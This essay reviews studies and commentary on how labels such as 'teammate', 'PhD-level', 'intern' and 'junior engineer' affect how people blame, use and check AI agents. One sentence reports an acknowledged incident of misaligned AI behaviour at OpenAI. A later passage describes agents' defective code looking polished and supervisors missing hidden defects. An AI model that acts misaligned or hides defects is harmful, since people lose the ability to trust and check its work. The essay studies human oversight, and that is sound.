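A person who shares work with an AI may also get more of the blame. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked people to imagine a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, but didn't tell them which member was at fault. In one experiment, 302 people imagined being on the team. They gave themselves 48 points of responsibility out of 100 when their teammate was an AI, and 41 when it was a person. In three further experiments, the difference was between 9 and 14 points, whether people judged themselves or somebody else.

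Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to autonomy. People thought the AI had less freedom to choose its actions, and so held the human more responsible. In the bank scenarios, calling the AI a teammate did not make people treat it as an equal.

Wiles and colleagues compared an AI employee with an AI tool and found that managers in their subgroup shifted responsibility from themselves to the AI. This seems to be the opposite of what Nyilasy and colleagues found, but they compared an AI with a person. Wiles and colleagues also had a group with a human employee, so their estimates allow that comparison too. The table gives the approximate share of responsibility that managers assigned to themselves.

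| | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI on the company's charts | 62% | 62% | 56% |
| AI on the company's charts | 51% | 42% | 57% |

In companies without AI on their organization charts, managers took somewhat more responsibility for an AI employee's work than for a person's, as Nyilasy and colleagues would predict, but in companies with AI on their charts, they took much less. These figures are imprecise, particularly in the bottom row, but they suggest that a title alone doesn't shift blame to an AI and an official position might.

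Krass describes a company with an agent called Kevin, where people respond to errors by asking, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Wiles says in HCAMag that people who make an error in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but if everyone called the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to think that Steve had made the error. She recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for what it does.

In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, Fuller (2026) gives the seemingly contrary advice to treat agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear limits, regular evaluation and people who remain responsible for oversight. A company can do this without giving an agent a human name or a manager who thinks of it as a subordinate, so the two recommendations are mostly compatible.

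### "PhD-level"

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. He compared GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-3 to a high-school student. Aschenbrenner had placed GPT-3 and GPT-4 several years of schooling lower, and there is no agreed way to determine whose comparisons are more accurate.

The biologist Claus Wilke, whom FlowingData quotes, objects that a doctorate isn't mainly a sign of exceptional intelligence. It takes tenacity, which Wilke thinks AI presumably has as long as somebody pays for the tokens. It also takes the ability to reason, to reflect on one's own thinking, and to keep improving an accurate mental model of a subject. Most importantly, doctoral students have to deal with facts that few people have encountered or written about.

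Part of this objection no longer holds, because a model has gone beyond what people had written down by disproving a central conjecture about a problem from 1946. Wilke's point about building up an understanding over years has held up better, since agents still struggle with long series of related assignments. "PhD-level" covers both knowing what an expert knows and being able to do the kind of work that earned the expert a doctorate, but a high score on science questions is evidence only of the knowledge.

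FlowingData adds that most people wouldn't want a PhD-level assistant, joking that it would respond to a question with more questions and take five to seven years to produce an answer full of uncertainty. It says most users want a quick answer from "a diligent intern". A higher title does not necessarily describe a more useful product.

### "Intern"

When OpenAI announced that it had reached its intern goal, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* said in its headline that the system would "carry out menial tasks". The article quotes OpenAI's definition, which doesn't use the word "menial" and includes work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also jokes that this intern won't be able to make coffee or find a box of paperclips. The headline writer probably got the idea of menial work from what people expect of human interns.

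The headline was partly right about how OpenAI uses its agents. They were most reliable at monitoring training runs, which many researchers would be glad to hand over. But someone who read only the headline would have badly underestimated a system that could sometimes do days of skilled work. Engadget avoided this by quoting the definition near the top of its report. The report opened by noting that the day before, OpenAI had acknowledged another incident of misaligned AI behaviour, which readers would not have guessed from the word "intern".

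Willison quotes Mollick's complaint that the intern analogy makes people use AI too narrowly. The complaint was about users more than headlines. OpenAI's researchers are a counterexample, since they run thousands of dollars' worth of agents a day, but they can see for themselves what the agents do. The analogy is more likely to limit how people use AI when they know only the job title.

Comparing AI with a machine can also mislead people. Mollick observed in One Useful Thing's *Blinded by Analogies*, written when ChatGPT was new, that first-time users thought of AI as a robot or a search engine, so they asked it for facts, which it often made up, and overlooked how well it did creative work. A company that starts calling its agent a tool instead of an intern may only replace one set of wrong expectations with another.

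### "Junior engineer"

Programmers often advise one another to treat a coding agent as a junior engineer, meaning they should review its code before using it. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) likens agents in its headline to "a toddler that needs to be overseen". Goldman reports that even Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, admitted to being overconfident about autonomous agents.

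The advice is practical because most software teams already have a procedure for reviewing a junior colleague's code. Its weakness is that agents and junior colleagues make different kinds of mistakes. A junior colleague's bad code often looks clumsy, so the reviewer knows to read it closely, while an agent's bad code can look as polished as its good code.

A job title that reminds people to check an AI's work won't help much if they don't know what to check for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people supervising AI agents, participants ran tests and inspected the results, but they often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although they were much better at finding defects on some tasks than on others.

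The comparison is also unfair to junior engineers, because it turns their job title into a synonym for unreliable work. Junior engineers learn from corrections and answer for their mistakes. They may hear the comparison as a hint that an agent could replace them. One manager told Wiles's team that putting AI on the organisation chart was a good way to make people feel easily replaceable. In the survey, managers whose leaders described AI like an employee worried more about their jobs, but reading about ALEX-3 did not increase such worries in the experiment. If AI titles do hurt morale, it is probably more because of what people think their employer intends than because of the word itself.

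### Modest titles and grand ones

A modest title might make people check an AI's work more carefully but also use the AI too little, and a grand title might do the opposite. The experiments support some of these effects much better than others.

The best-supported effect of a modest title is that it makes people less willing to try a system. In Khadpe and colleagues' experiment, describing the bot as incompetent halved the average rating for willingness to try it. This only partly fits Mollick's concern about underuse, which was about people who already used AI but gave it the wrong work. Once participants were using the bot, the description of its competence had no detectable effect on how they wrote to it.

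There is also fair evidence that giving an AI system a grand title leads to disappointment, but the effect was clear only in comparison with a label as extreme as "toddler". The effect might be smaller for current systems, which can exceed even the expectations that a grand title creates.

The evidence that a modest title improves checking is weak. None of these experiments compared how many errors people caught in the same work under the titles "intern" and "senior researcher". Wiles and colleagues varied whether the AI was a tool or an employee, not how senior it was, and Chen and colleagues compared machines and tools with companions. Their results suggest that people check less carefully when they think of an AI as a person, at least in some settings. "Intern" suggests inexperience, which could encourage checking, but it also refers to a person, which could discourage checking by suggesting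 that somebody else is responsible for the work.

Experience with AI may not protect people from this. The managers who checked ALEX-3's work least carefully came from companies where managers were more likely to use AI every week and to believe it helped them do their jobs better.
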